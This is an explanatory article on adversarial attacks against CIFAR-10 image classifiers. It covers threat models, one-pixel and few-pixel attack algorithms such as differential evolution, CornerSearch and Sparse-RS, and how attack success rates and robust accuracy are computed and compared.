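# Comparing attack success rates across adversarial attack tools on CIFAR-10

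## CIFAR-10, pixel perturbations and attack tools

An adversarial attack alters an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels. Some attacks change the whole image by a barely visible amount, while others recolour only one or a few pixels. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) reported success rates between 22.6% and 72.9% for one-pixel changes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, depending on the classifier and the version of the test images. Attacks have grown stronger since. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), an attack that had full access to the classifier and could recolour ten pixels left an ordinary classifier labelling only 0.1% of 2,000 test images correctly.

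### The dataset

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew CIFAR-10 from a larger collection, the 80 million tiny images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). The test set holds 10,000 images, exactly 1,000 per class, and the other 50,000 are for training. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks, which might count as either automobiles or trucks, appear in neither. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, with 1,024 each for red, green and blue.

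According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* (2021), the dataset dates from 2009 and its creators intended it for evaluating generative models. It later became an image classification benchmark, on which classifiers now have little room for improvement. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best clean accuracy (the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly) of 99.5%.

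Researchers still compare adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10, largely because it is convenient. Each image has only 3,072 numbers, so searching for an attack takes little compute. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) could run their search directly on CIFAR-10 images, but for ImageNet, whose larger photographs have 49 times as many numbers each, they first looked for ways to shrink the search. CIFAR-10 also has many ready-made targets. Bunzel counted 98 published CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist one common kind of attack, against 30 for ImageNet. Older CIFAR-10 results also provide a baseline. For example, *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of three evolutionary searches for one-pixel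 attacks on the dataset.

The small size of CIFAR-10 images limits what a one-pixel result means. One pixel is 1/1,024 of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1/50,000 of the ImageNet images that Su and colleagues attacked in 2017. Their one-pixel attack succeeded on 16.04% of those ImageNet images. They attacked a different classifier on ImageNet, so image size may not fully explain the difference from CIFAR-10.

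Published rates may also come from different versions of CIFAR-10, so it helps to check which one a paper used. Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, distributes a test set of 300,000 images under the same name. Su and colleagues got their higher figures on this set and noticed that it contained duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred images, some with stray bad pixels.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

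Roith and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered image that is similar to the original but for which the classifier's most probable label differs from the true one. In early papers, "similar" meant similar to the human eye. A program cannot measure that directly, so researchers instead calculate a distance between the two images and set a limit on it.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label. For a photograph of a cat, any of the other nine CIFAR-10 labels counts as a success. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, such as "ship". Because every targeted success is also an untargeted success, Su and colleagues launched nine targeted attacks on each image in their Kaggle experiments, one for each wrong label, and counted the untargeted attack as successful if at least one worked.

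Attackers also differ in what they can see of the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output would change if each of the image's 3,072 numbers changed slightly. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits an image and receives only the classifier's probabilities for all ten classes. In a label-only attack, which Roith and colleagues call decision-based, the attacker receives only the predicted label. Many authors call both score-based and label-only attacks "black-box". The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues is score-based.

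A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker can see.

### Three limits on the same image

Take one CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship and suppose that one pixel in the hull is black. Rescale its 3,072 colour values so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes the smallest possible step 1/255. Let δ be the list of 3,072 differences between the altered image and the original. Three measures of δ recur throughout the literature:

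- L0 counts the entries that have changed and ignores how far they moved.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²).
- L-infinity is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

With an L0 limit of one pixel, the attacker can change one pixel to any colour, such as from black to white, but must leave the other 1,023 unchanged. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the attacker can change every colour value by up to eight steps, so a black pixel stays nearly black. With an L2 limit of 0.5, the attacker can change every colour value by about 2.3 steps, or change one value by 127 steps and the rest hardly at all.

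| Limit | Colour values open to change | Largest change to one value, in steps | Largest possible L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, one pixel | 3, at one position | 255 | 1.73 |
| L0, 20 pixels | 60, at 20 positions | 255 | 7.75 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 3,072 | 8 | 1.74 |
| L2, 0.5 | 3,072 | 127 | 0.50 |

RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers, uses the 8/255 and 0.5 limits, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a limit of 20 pixels for classifiers trained to resist attacks. Turning one black pixel white produces almost the same L2 distance (1.73) as shifting every colour value by eight steps (1.74), but a white dot on a dark hull is easy to see, while the eight-step shift is hard to notice. One kind of limit cannot be converted into another, and changing only one pixel does not make an attack smaller than one that changes every pixel. Su and colleagues explain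 that the usual attack changes all pixels and limits the overall strength of the change, while theirs limits the number of pixels but not the strength.

### One pixel or one colour value

In this literature, "pixel" can mean either a position in the image, with its red, green and blue values together, or just one of those values. A count of changed pixels can therefore differ by a factor of three depending on the meaning used. The dataset's documentation also mixes the two meanings. Krizhevsky's description of the file format lists 3,072 "pixel" bytes for an image with 1,024 positions.

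The original one-pixel paper has the same ambiguity. Su and colleagues treat every number in the image as one pixel in their formula, and they describe a one-pixel change as a move along a single axis of the input space. That is right for a greyscale image. However, their program encodes each change as two coordinates and a red, a green and a blue value, so it can change three numbers in the image at once and move along three axes.

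Later papers count changes in different ways. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts positions, and each changed position may take any colour. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) defines its norms over all input values, so one recoloured pixel can count as three. Multiplying a pixel limit by three does not give an equivalent limit on colour values. Any change to 20 pixels fits within a limit of 60 colour values, but an attacker allowed to change 60 colour values could scatter them over 60 positions. From here on, a pixel is one position with its three colour values, and an L0 limit is the largest number of pixels that an attack may change.

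Counting positions also fixes the size of the one-pixel search. The attacker picks one of 1,024 positions and then one of 256 levels for each of red, green and blue:

1,024 × 256³ = 1,024 × 16,777,216 = 17,179,869,184

Changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image to any colour gives about 17 billion candidates, including 1,024 that repaint a pixel in its own colour and so change nothing. An attacker who could change only one colour channel of one pixel would have 3,072 × 256 = 786,432 candidates, about 22,000 times fewer. An attacker who could change two pixels would have about 1.5 × 10²⁰.

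Each image that an attacker submits to the classifier is a query, and attackers can rarely make billions of queries. Roith and colleagues allowed 10,000 per image in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Within that limit, a one-pixel attack could test fewer than one in 1.7 million candidates. One-pixel programs therefore sample candidates and refine them. Su and colleagues used differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates by combining them and keeping the better ones. When such a program fails on an image, an untested candidate may still succeed.

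### Attacks, implementations and libraries

An attack is an algorithm that searches for an altered image. An implementation is one piece of code for that algorithm, with its own default settings. A library is a collection of implementations that a user can install and call. People use "tool" for all three, which causes confusion when two groups report different success rates for what they both call the same attack.

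Six libraries account for much of the published code: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox), Torchattacks, AdvLib and DeepRobust. Cinà and colleagues collected the gradient-based attacks from all six and added the original authors' code where they could get it. This gave them 102 implementations of 20 attacks, and implementations of the same attack did not always perform alike. For APGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, the AdvLib version was among the best performers on CIFAR-10 and the ART version was among the worst.

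Of the 102 implementations, 42 work under an L2 limit and 33 under an L-infinity limit, but only six work under an L0 limit. *AttackBench* covers only gradient-based attacks, so those six do not include the one-pixel attack, which uses no gradients.

RobustBench provides a ranking of classifiers and a repository of trained models that other researchers can download and attack. It is sometimes listed with these libraries, though its purpose is different.

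### Standard and adversarially trained classifiers

A standard classifier learns only from ordinary training images. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the classifier during training and adds the altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack. On an early leaderboard from about 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed a standard classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The best adversarially trained entry at that time had 65.87% robust accuracy. Bunzel later reviewed 98 models published up to 2024. The best robust accuracy was 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. The averages were 53.44% robust and 87.49% clean, so more robust classifiers generally make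 more mistakes on unmodified images than standard ones.

The protection is also specific to the kind of attack used in training. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes three networks with the same architecture that were trained against different attacks. When the paper's own attack could change 20 pixels, the network trained against L-infinity attacks kept a robust accuracy of 4.6%, while the two trained against attacks on a limited number of pixels kept 34.8% and 58.0%. It is therefore hard to judge an adversarially trained classifier's resistance to pixel attacks without knowing which attack it was trained against.

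### Two questions, two designs

People use attack success rates to compare the strength of attacks or the robustness of classifiers, and each comparison needs its own experiment.

To find the stronger attack, an experimenter keeps the classifier, images, perturbation limit and query budget the same and changes only the attack. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues did this by running every implementation on the whole CIFAR-10 test set with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They repeated this on five classifiers because an attack can do well against one and badly against another.

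To find out which classifier is more robust, an experimenter runs the same attack on each one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built its leaderboard this way from more than 120 evaluations with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. The attack has to be strong against every classifier on the list, because a classifier that happens to defeat a weak attack looks more robust than it is.

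*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares sPGD, a white-box attack that follows gradients, with Sparse-RS, a random search that needs only the classifier's outputs, at a limit of 20 pixels. Against a classifier trained on L-infinity attacks, the better version of sPGD was the stronger attack, leaving a robust accuracy of 9.7% compared with 16.3% for Sparse-RS. Against a classifier trained on sPGD itself, Sparse-RS was stronger, leaving 35.2% compared with 75.0% for sPGD. Testing the second classifier with sPGD alone would therefore have overstated its robust accuracy by more than a factor of two.

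Figures collected from separate papers usually fit neither design. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) tabulates a success rate of 42–71% for differential evolution and about 40% for genetic algorithms. The first figure was measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with several types of network, and the second on CIFAR-10 with distilled networks (networks trained to reproduce another network's outputs). The review rates genetic algorithms as less efficient, but these two figures alone don't show whether genetic algorithms search less well or distilled networks are harder to fool.

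## How one-pixel and few-pixel attack programs search

A one-pixel attack program can test only a small fraction of the 17 billion possible changes, so two programs can reach different success rates on the same images and classifier because one searches better. Programs differ in which changes they can try and in how they use the classifier's outputs to choose the next change to test.

### Differential evolution

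Su and colleagues' program represents each changed pixel with five numbers (x, y, red, green and blue), so a three-pixel candidate has 15 numbers and a five-pixel candidate has 25. It submits each recoloured image to the classifier and uses one of the class probabilities as the candidate's fitness. In a targeted attack, the program tries to raise the probability of the target class, and in an untargeted attack, it tries to lower the probability of the true class.

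The search goes as follows:

1. The program draws 400 random candidates. It spreads their coordinates evenly over the image and draws their colour values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
2. For each of the 400 parents, it builds one child by combining three randomly chosen members of the population.
3. It submits every child and compares it with its own parent. The fitter of the two stays in the population.
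4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 generations, or until the fitness passes a set threshold.

In standard differential evolution, the formula for a child is

child = a + F × (b − c)

where a, b and c are three different candidates and F sets the size of the step. Su and colleagues use F = 0.5. Many versions of differential evolution also mix some of the parent's numbers into the child, a step known as crossover, but theirs does not.

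Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label a photograph of a ship as "airplane" and uses only four candidates, P, Q, S and T. With invented probabilities, one generation might look like this:

| Parent | x, y, red, green, blue | Probability of "airplane" | Child | Child's probability | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 12, 200, 40, 60 | 0.04 | Q + 0.5 × (T − S) = 16, 6, 190, 200, 0 | 0.13 | child |
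| Q | 20, 8, 100, 220, 30 | 0.10 | T + 0.5 × (P − S) = 4, 12, 255, 40, 30 | 0.06 | parent |
| S | 14, 20, 60, 120, 200 | 0.02 | P + 0.5 × (Q − T) = 17, 8, 130, 110, 25 | 0.05 | child |
| T | 6, 16, 240, 80, 100 | 0.07 | S + 0.5 × (Q − P) = 19, 18, 10, 210, 185 | 0.03 | parent |

The x coordinate of P's child is 20 + 0.5 × (6 − 14) = 16. Its blue value is 30 + 0.5 × (100 − 200) = −20, which is not a valid colour value, so the program in this example raises it to 0. The program also lowers the red value of Q's child from 310 to 255. The generation raises the best probability from 0.10 to 0.13 and uses four queries, in addition to the four used for the original candidates.

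The child of S has a probability of 0.05 and survives, while the child of Q has 0.06 and drops out, because each child competes only with its own parent. Su and colleagues value this rule because it keeps the population diverse. If the best four of all eight survived instead, the candidates would soon resemble one another.

The paper gives the formula as a + F × (b + c), with a plus sign where the standard formula has a minus, which is almost certainly a misprint. With the minus sign, b and c cancel out on average, so the children have the same average as their parents, but the plus sign with F = 0.5 would double that average. The x coordinates start with an average of 16.5, so the first children would average 33, which is outside an image 32 pixels wide. In the example, P's child would become (30, 26, 250, 320, 180). The plus sign would also stop the search from narrowing. The difference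 b − c is large while the candidates are scattered and shrinks as they gather around a promising pixel, so the children land far away at first and later explore that pixel's surroundings. The sum b + c does not shrink in this way.

Implementations can also differ in how they handle colour values outside the valid range of 0 to 255. With Su and colleagues' starting distribution, about 32% of colour values fall outside this range, and about 68% of candidates have at least one such value. The paper's method section gives no rule for correcting them. If a program moves them to the nearest valid value, many pixels start at 0 or 255 in some channel. Redrawing the values avoids this.

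The stopping thresholds depend on the experiment. In the targeted attacks on the Kaggle images, the search ends once the probability of the target class exceeds 50%, which guarantees that the attack has succeeded. But the target class can also be the most probable at 35% if each of the other nine has less, so the program may keep making queries after it has already succeeded. In the untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the search ends once the true class falls below 5%. This would guarantee a wrong label with ten classes, because at least one of the other nine would have more than 10%, but not with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because the other 999 could each have about 0.1%. The program therefore finishes by comparing the probability of the true class with that of the most probable wrong class.

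A search that never stops early uses 400 + 100 × 400 = 40,400 queries, so nine targeted searches on one image use 363,600. For the targeted attacks on the original CIFAR-10 test set, Su and colleagues saved time by cutting the population to 300 and the number of generations to 50, saying that attacks on the Kaggle images always succeeded in early iterations. Their evaluation counts do not quite fit this explanation. Against VGG16, one of their three networks, producing an adversarial image took 20,000 evaluations on average, which is 50 generations of 400. Some attacks must have taken longer, so the shorter search may have missed some targeted successes.

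Su and colleagues also plotted how the fitness changed during successful attacks on 30 Kaggle images. On some images it improved smoothly, which suggests that combining good candidates produced better ones. On others it improved abruptly between two generations, as it would if the program had found a good pixel by luck.

### Random search as a baseline

To measure how much differential evolution improves on chance, Su and colleagues compared it with random search. Random search picks a position and a colour at random, submits the changed image and tries again if the label is still correct. Each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. An attacker who sees only the predicted label can run it, because it doesn't require the probabilities.

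If a share p of all candidates would fool the classifier, the chance that at least one of n random attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The number of attempts therefore largely determines how strong the baseline is, and the paper gives two different numbers. It first describes 100 random changes per image, then states that random search and differential evolution both used 80,000 evaluations. With 100 attempts, random search has an even chance of success only if about 119 million of the 17 billion candidates (0.7%) work. With 80,000 attempts, about 149,000 working candidates are enough. Neither 100 nor 80,000 matches the 40,000 evaluations that 100 generations of 400 children would take.

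Differential evolution had a higher success rate than random search on all three networks, and its lead was largest on VGG16. If random search had only 100 attempts, part of that lead may come from differential evolution making more queries. If both had 80,000, the lead is much better evidence that the evolutionary search itself helps.

### Trying every extreme colour

There is also a way to avoid luck altogether. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, shortened the list of candidates until a program could try them all. Their attack, CornerSearch, sets each of a pixel's three colour values to either its minimum or its maximum. This leaves eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan. If red, green and blue are the three axes of a cube, these are its corners. A CIFAR-10 image then has

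8 × 1,024 = 8,192

one-pixel candidates. CornerSearch submits all of them and stops if any receives a wrong label.

Extreme colours are a sensible choice because they allow the largest changes. If the classifier's scores changed linearly with colour values, one of the eight corners would always be the most harmful colour. Neural networks are nonlinear, so an orange or mid-grey pixel may succeed where all eight corners fail. The 8,192 candidates are one in 2,097,152 of all possible one-pixel changes.

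For a given classifier and set of images, trying all 8,192 corner changes always gives the same success rate, regardless of random seed, and extra queries cannot raise it. Differential evolution can achieve a higher rate by finding colours other than the corners that work, or a lower one by missing corners that would have worked. Neither program can exceed the true one-pixel success rate, which only a test of all 17 billion possible changes would measure. The enumeration needs about a fifth as many queries as a full run of differential evolution.

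Showing that no one-pixel change of any colour can fool the classifier on an image requires a proof rather than an attack. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that breaks this problem into smaller ones. Existing tools can prove that a classifier keeps its label however an attacker recolours a chosen set of pixels. The method chooses these sets so that every group of, say, three pixels lies within at least one of them. If the proof succeeds for every set, no three-pixel attack exists for that image. For one-pixel attacks, each of the 1,024 pixels only has to be in at least one set.

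### OPPSLA and the order of the candidates

An attacker who wants to limit queries will want to test the most promising candidates first. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) presents a way to automate this ordering. It starts with a sketch, a program whose overall structure is set but whose conditions are left blank. A synthesizer called OPPSLA then fills in conditions on the image's pixels and the classifier's output. For example, a condition might test whether the last change reduced the probability of the true class by more than a certain amount. If it did, the program could try the neighbouring pixels next.

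OPPSLA uses a set of training images to choose the conditions, aiming for a program that needs few queries. Its search is inspired by the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Such a search generally makes a small random change to its current solution and measures the result. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse result, with a probability that falls as the result gets worse. Suppose the current program averages 600 queries per training image and an edited version averages 650. If the search accepts q extra queries with probability e^(−q/100), it will accept this edit with a probability of 0.61. It would accept an edit that adds 300 queries with a probability of only 0.05. Accepting some worse programs helps the search escape from a program that no single small edit can improve. Differential evolution never accepts a worse candidate, because a child replaces its parent only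 if it is fitter.

OPPSLA therefore does much of its work before the attack begins. Differential evolution has to start a new search for every image, while a finished OPPSLA program can be run on new images right away. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* also reports that the programs transfer to classifiers other than the one they were written for.

All programs that eventually try every candidate on the list have the same final success rate, so better conditions can only reduce the number of queries they need. Suppose that four of the 8,192 extreme-colour candidates for an image would fool the classifier. A program that tries candidates in random order will reach the first of these after about 1,640 queries on average, and a program with a good order might need fewer than 100, but both succeed. If no candidate works, both submit all 8,192 and fail. Order affects the success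 rate only when the query budget runs out before the end of the list. A program that skips unpromising candidates saves queries even on images where no candidate works, but it may also skip one that would have worked.

### From one pixel to several

Trying every candidate stops being practical at two pixels, even with only eight colours.

| Pixels changed | Sets of positions | Candidates with extreme colours | Candidates with any colour |
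|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 523,776 | 33,521,664 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 3 | 178,433,024 | 9.1 × 10¹⁰ | 8.4 × 10²⁹ |

CornerSearch deals with this by reusing what it learned from the single pixels. If none of the 8,192 changes works alone, it ranks them by how far each one moved the classifier towards a particular wrong class. It makes one such ranking for each wrong class and another for whichever wrong class came closest to overtaking the true one. The program then draws two changes from the top N of a ranking and applies them together. It draws the change at rank i with probability

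(2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, the change at the top has a 1.99% chance of being drawn and the one at the bottom 0.01%. If no pair works after a set number of draws, the program tries groups of three, then four, and so on up to a limit. The program stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.

None of these combinations depends on the result of another, so the program can save time by submitting them in large batches. But it ranks each change by the effect it has on its own. Two pixels that have little effect separately but a large effect together will both rank low, so the program is unlikely to combine them. The rankings still seem to be a good guide. On the CIFAR-10 classifier that Croce and Hein attacked, CornerSearch changed a median of two pixels, compared with 11 and 12 for two white-box attacks.

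Croce and Hein also built a less conspicuous version of CornerSearch, which may only brighten or darken a pixel. The limit on each change is lower where the surrounding colours vary less, so smooth areas such as clear sky stay almost untouched. With two possible changes per pixel, the first stage has 2,048 candidates. This version's success rates are not comparable with those of ordinary CornerSearch because the threat model is different.

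### Sparse-RS

CornerSearch spends thousands of queries on single pixels before it tries a combination. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, start with a combination and improve it. Their program keeps the eight extreme colours and works with a fixed number of pixels, k:

1. It picks k positions at random and gives each one a random extreme colour.
2. It restores some of these pixels to their original colours and recolours the same number of other pixels at random. The remaining pixels stay as they are.
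3. It submits the new image and keeps it if the loss has fallen. Otherwise it returns to the previous version.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the classifier gives a wrong label or the query budget runs out.

For untargeted attacks, the loss is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any wrong class. If an image of a ship scores 6.0 for "ship" and 4.5 for "truck", the loss is 1.5. A negative loss means the classifier has mislabelled the image. This loss measures progress more directly than the probability of the true class, which Su and colleagues used for untargeted attacks. That probability can fall from 90% to 60% without any wrong class getting close to 60%, if the lost 30 points are spread over the nine wrong classes.

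A pixel that stays in the set also keeps its colour. If the program has found the right position but the wrong colour, it can correct the colour only by dropping the pixel and picking it again later. The program always changes all k pixels, on the expectation that larger changes will succeed sooner. A success with 24 pixels therefore doesn't rule out success with fewer.

The program swaps fewer pixels over time, so it explores early and refines what it has found later. According to the extended version, *Sparse-RS* (2020), a run on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 10,000 queries begins by swapping 15% of the k pixels. The share drops to 7.5% after 50 queries and to 6% after 200, eventually reaching 1.5% after 8,000. The program rounds the result to a whole number and always swaps at least one pixel. With k = 24, it swaps four pixels at a time for the first 50 queries, two for the next 150 and one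 from then on.

With k = 1, Sparse-RS is close to plain random search. It has only one pixel to swap, so every step tries a new random position with a new random colour. The loss determines which version the program keeps but has almost no influence on what it tries next. Because draws can repeat, 10,000 queries cover only about 70% of the 8,192 candidates, while CornerSearch covers them all with fewer queries. Sparse-RS is much better suited to attacks on several pixels.

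Its authors also worked out how fast the search should be in a simplified case. They assume a linear classifier whose input consists of d features that are either on or off. The program flips k features at a time, and it has finished when all k are among the m most harmful. Suppose that i of them already are, and that the program swaps one feature per step. It makes progress if it drops one of the k − i unhelpful features, which has a probability of (k − i)/k, and picks one of the m − i harmful features that it is not yet using, which has a probability of (m − i)/(d − k). The expected number of queries for this step is

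k(d − k) / ((k − i)(m − i))

Adding this up from i = 0 to i = k − 1 gives the expected total, which is about 1,500 queries for 3,072 features, 24 changes and a goal of the 200 most harmful features. Measuring the effect of every feature separately would take about 3,072 queries. The search needs fewer because it accepts a good set of features instead of requiring the best one. Croce and colleagues note that the result does not carry over directly to neural networks, although most modern ones are approximately linear in a small enough region around an image.

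Sparse-RS and differential evolution both compare two scores to decide what to keep, so they rely on the classifier scoring the same image consistently. *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes a defence, DefEnSyn, that makes those scores vary. It gives the classifier several short repair programs, each of which overwrites a few of the classifier's internal values, and picks one at random for every input. The same image can therefore receive different scores on different queries, so an attacker cannot be sure whether a change helped. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen report that DefEnSyn increased the robustness of ImageNet classifiers by 44% against black-box attacks with an L0 limit, though the repairs themselves, rather than the random choice between them, may account for much of that gain.

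### σ-zero, a search with gradients

A white-box attacker can use gradients to identify which pixels matter. Keeping the number of changes low is harder. The L0 count does not depend on how far a value has moved, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation. If δ is the list of changes to the 3,072 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, the approximate count is

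δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + … + δ₃₀₇₂²/(δ₃₀₇₂² + σ)

with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 8/255 as about 0.5, and the smallest possible change of 1/255 as 0.015.

The attack minimises a classification loss plus this count divided by 3,072. While the label is still correct, the loss is the margin between the true class and the best wrong class, plus 1. Once the label is wrong, the loss is zero. Because the divided count can never exceed 1, any image that fools the classifier has a lower total than any image that does not. Each iteration has four steps:

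1. The program computes the gradient of the total and rescales it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. It moves the colour values in the direction that lowers the total and clips them to the valid range. The step size starts at 1, the full range of a colour value, and shrinks during the run.
3. It cancels every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.
4. If the classifier now gives a wrong label, it raises the threshold so that fewer changes survive the next round. Otherwise it lowers the threshold.

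The search therefore alternates between two tasks. While the classifier is still correct, the loss pushes the image towards a wrong label. After a success, only the smooth count has an effect, and it pulls the changes back towards zero. This pull is more than a hundred times stronger on a change of 0.05 than on a change of 0.3, so small changes disappear first while large ones stay. The threshold is still essential, because in separate tests of the components, the smooth count alone led the program to make small changes to every colour value.

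σ-zero does not stop at its first success. It runs for a set number of iterations, 1,000 in the main experiments, and returns the successful image with the fewest changes. An experimenter who only wants to know whether the attack succeeds within a fixed limit can stop it as soon as it does, which saves many queries. The attack counts colour values, not pixels.

For some time, gradients seemed to be of little help in this kind of attack. In 2022, Croce and colleagues found that Sparse-RS, which uses only the classifier's output scores, beat every white-box attack they tested on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. They attributed this to the L0 limit being discrete, which suits random swaps better than gradual changes. More recently, the gradient-based attack σ-zero, with a limit of 24 colour values, had a higher success rate than Sparse-RS on all four robust CIFAR-10 classifiers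 in the main comparison. Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries per image there, compared with 10,000 in the experiments by Croce and colleagues.

### Borrowed gradients

Some attackers cannot see inside the target but have a similar classifier of their own, called a surrogate. The attack in *GreedyPixel* (2025) ranks the image's pixels using gradients computed on the surrogate. It then alters the pixels one at a time in that order, using the target's outputs to guide the changes. *GreedyPixel* reports success rates comparable to those of white-box attacks.

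The surrogate ranks the pixels, a job for which CornerSearch uses its first 8,192 queries, so *GreedyPixel* can begin with promising pixels without querying the target about each one. How well this works depends on whether the two classifiers are sensitive to the same pixels. *GreedyPixel* then builds up its change one pixel at a time. Croce and Hein rejected this approach for CornerSearch because a poor early choice affects everything that follows, and because retesting all the pixels after each change would take too many queries. The ranking in *GreedyPixel* reduces the number of queries but does not remove the risk of a poor early choice.

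An attacker with a surrogate also has more information than Sparse-RS's threat model allows, so a higher success rate for GreedyPixel would not show that its search is better. The white-box attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* needs no surrogate. The paper's title indicates that the program uses gradients to propose changes and the measured loss to decide which ones to keep.

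## Computing a success rate and its uncertainty

Two researchers with identical attack results can report different success rates if one divides by all the images and the other divides only by those the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. A reader who knows the clean accuracy can convert one rate into the other.

### All images or only the correct ones

Take an invented example. An experimenter tests a classifier on N = 1,000 images. The classifier labels C = 870 of them correctly, and a one-pixel attack then fools it on S = 261 of those 870. These three counts are enough for all the usual measures:

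| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | C / N | 870 / 1,000 = 87.0% |
| Success rate on correct images | S / C | 261 / 870 = 30.0% |
| Robust accuracy | (C − S) / N | 609 / 1,000 = 60.9% |
| Error rate after the attack, on all images | (N − C + S) / N | 391 / 1,000 = 39.1% |
| Loss of accuracy | S / N | 261 / 1,000 = 26.1% |

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, calculate the success rate on correct images only, to keep the classifier's own mistakes out of it. They connect it to the two accuracies with a simple formula:

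robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate on correct images)

In the example, 0.870 × (1 − 0.300) = 0.609. If a paper reports only the two accuracies, the formula also works in reverse:

success rate on correct images = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

This gives 1 − 0.609 / 0.870 = 0.300.

Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% overstates an attack's success rate because it includes images the classifier gets wrong without an attack. In the example, this method gives 39.1%, but the classifier made 130 of those 391 mistakes before any attack. A program that returned every image unchanged would score 13.0%.

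The distortion is largest for weak attacks, and one-pixel attacks are often weak. If the attack had fooled only 26 of the 870 correctly classified images, its success rate on those images would be 3.0%, while the error rate after the attack would be 15.6%. If it had fooled 861, the two rates would be nearly equal, at 99.0% and 99.1%. The best robust classifier that Bunzel reviewed had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, so attacks succeeded on 19.6% of the images it had classified correctly, while its error rate under attack was 24.7%.

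The conversion only works if both accuracies come from the same images. Researchers often measure clean accuracy on the whole test set but run a slow attack on a small sample. If the classifier in the example had 89% clean accuracy on the whole test set but 87% on the 1,000 attacked images, dividing by 89% would give a success rate of 31.6% instead of 30.0%. The experimenter must also keep counting the 130 original mistakes as mistakes, because an attack that alters those images may push a few of them to the correct label by accident, which would make the classifier look more robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid this by attacking only images the classifier originally labels correctly.

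The choice of measure can change which classifier looks better. Suppose another classifier has 95.0% clean accuracy and the attack fools it on 35.0% of its correct images. Its robust accuracy is 61.8%, slightly above the 60.9% of the classifier in the example, although the attack has a higher success rate against it. Robust accuracy better shows how often a classifier will be right under attack, while the success rate on correct images better shows how much of its performance the attack destroys.

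Authors can publish the counts so that readers don't have to do the conversion. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), which attacks language models that classify text, reports the number of successful attacks, failed attacks, and samples skipped because the model already misclassified them. In the example, these counts would be 261, 609 and 130. The paper excludes skipped samples from the success rate but includes them in the denominator of the accuracy under attack, so the two figures add up to 100% only if the model's original accuracy is perfect.

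### What counts as fooling the classifier

There is also more than one definition of a success. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three, depending on what the label of the altered image has to differ from:

- the label that the classifier gave the original image (a prediction change)
- the true label of the original image (a corrupted instance)
- the true label of the altered image (an error)

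The last two definitions agree as long as the alteration does not turn a ship into something else, which recolouring one pixel is very unlikely to do. All three agree on images that the classifier labelled correctly, but they differ on images that it got wrong. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a ship "truck" and the attack changes the label to "airplane". The prediction has changed, but the label was wrong both before and after the attack. If the attack instead changes "truck" to "ship", it has corrected the classifier but still counts as a success under the first definition.

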